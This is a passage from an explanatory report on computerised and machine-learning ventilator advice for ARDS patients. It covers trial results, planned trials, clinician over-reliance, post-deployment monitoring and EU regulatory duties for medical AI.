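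The researchers could analyse the primary outcome, average driving pressure, in 67 patients. It was 0.34 cmH2O lower with advice (95% interval from 2.22 lower to 1.54 higher). The interval includes the 2 cmH2O reduction they had hoped to detect, so the trial was too imprecise to rule out that effect. Driving pressure averaged just under 14 cmH2O in both groups, already below the usual limit of 15, which left limited room for improvement.

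Clinicians followed about 60% of the advice on most settings and 44% of the advice on pressure support, a mode that assists the patient's own breaths. This partial adherence alone could have kept the trial from detecting a benefit. If following every recommendation lowered driving pressure by 2 cmH2O, following 60% of them might lower it by about 1.2. The trial measured the combined effect of the advice and the clinicians' response to it, which is also the effect a hospital would get from installing the system.

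Blood oxygen measures improved during pressure support, but this was one of many secondary outcomes, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests. Eighteen of the 48 patients with advice died, compared with 12 of the 47 without. Chance could easily produce that gap in a trial of this size. Among patients who never needed an artificial lung outside the body, the death rates were 37% with advice and 39% without.

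A trial in children had a better result. Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, reports that 248 children with ARDS received either usual care or ventilation with computerised advice that aimed to keep them in a target range. Robinder Khemani, who led the trial, said those in the advice group came off the ventilator sooner. Advice can therefore affect time on a ventilator, at least in children, but the trial provides little evidence about policies learned from adults' records.

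### Randomised trials of learned systems

Trials.co's *Machine Learning Ventilator Decision System VS. Standard Controlled Ventilation* (2021) lists a plan to randomise 300 adults. The entry doesn't describe how the system learns. The sponsor last updated it in November 2021, when the trial's status was "not yet recruiting". Its primary outcome is time on the ventilator, which early deaths would shorten.

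Another planned trial would randomise 200 children and compare their ventilator-free days. According to Tundra Space's *AI-Guided Mechanical Ventilation in Children*, the trial had not begun recruiting in July 2026. It would test advice from large language models, so even a clear success would be weak evidence for offline reinforcement learning.

*Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback to improve lung-protective ventilation in patients with ARDS* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents the protocol of a randomised trial, REALVENT. An algorithm analyses the ventilator's pressure and flow curves, and clinicians receive feedback. The trial plans to enrol 208 patients (Veeva, *REal-time Algorithm-driven Ventilation feedback to improve lung-protective ventilation*), which is enough to detect a substantial change in how clinicians ventilate but too few to detect a realistic change in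 mortality.

### Over-reliance on advice

Clinicians over-rely on advice when they accept a recommendation they would have rejected on their own judgment. The IntelliLung study can't measure this because its clinicians never see the recommendations. The share of advice that clinicians follow doesn't measure it either. Suppose a program makes 80 good recommendations and 20 bad ones. One team follows 60 of the good ones and none of the bad. Another accepts 60 without much thought, and 12 of those are bad. Both teams have followed 60% of the advice, but only the first has protected its patients from all of the program's errors.

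It is safer to test whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations on simulated patients. Researchers can mix deliberately wrong recommendations with sound ones and count how many of each clinicians accept. The test should include errors that are hard to notice. A tidal volume of 15 ml/kg would alarm any intensive-care doctor, but PEEP 5 with 40% oxygen is an ordinary combination, and a tired doctor might accept it for a patient who needs much more support.

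### Monitoring and legal duties

A program can also get worse after installation, for example because a hospital changes its treatment protocol or takes blood samples less often. Deaths accumulate too slowly to reveal this promptly. In a unit with 500 ventilated patients a year and a death rate of 25%, about 125 would die in a typical year, give or take about 10 by chance. If the program raised the death rate to 28%, the 15 extra deaths might be mistaken for chance variation. Tracking missing inputs, rejected recommendations and hours of dangerously low oxygen would give an earlier warning.

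Agreement between clinicians and the program becomes even less useful as a measure once clinicians can see the advice, because it rises when they follow the program, whether or not the program is right. The new records also include settings that the program chose. If developers retrain on those records, a poor pattern of settings that the program introduced will look like well-supported clinical practice.

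Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that recommends treatment is a medical device. Software whose errors could cause serious harm falls into the higher risk classes, and an independent certification body must review it before sale. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence, keep monitoring the product in use and report serious incidents. Theilen and colleagues say they follow the regulation, as well as standards for clinical studies of devices and for medical software development. These rules govern how they build and study the program, but following them doesn't amount to approval for treating patients.

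The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs outside certification. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee and override it. The people overseeing it must also be able to guard against relying on it too much. For ventilator advice, clinicians need enough time and information to judge when to reject a recommendation, as well as a button for doing so.
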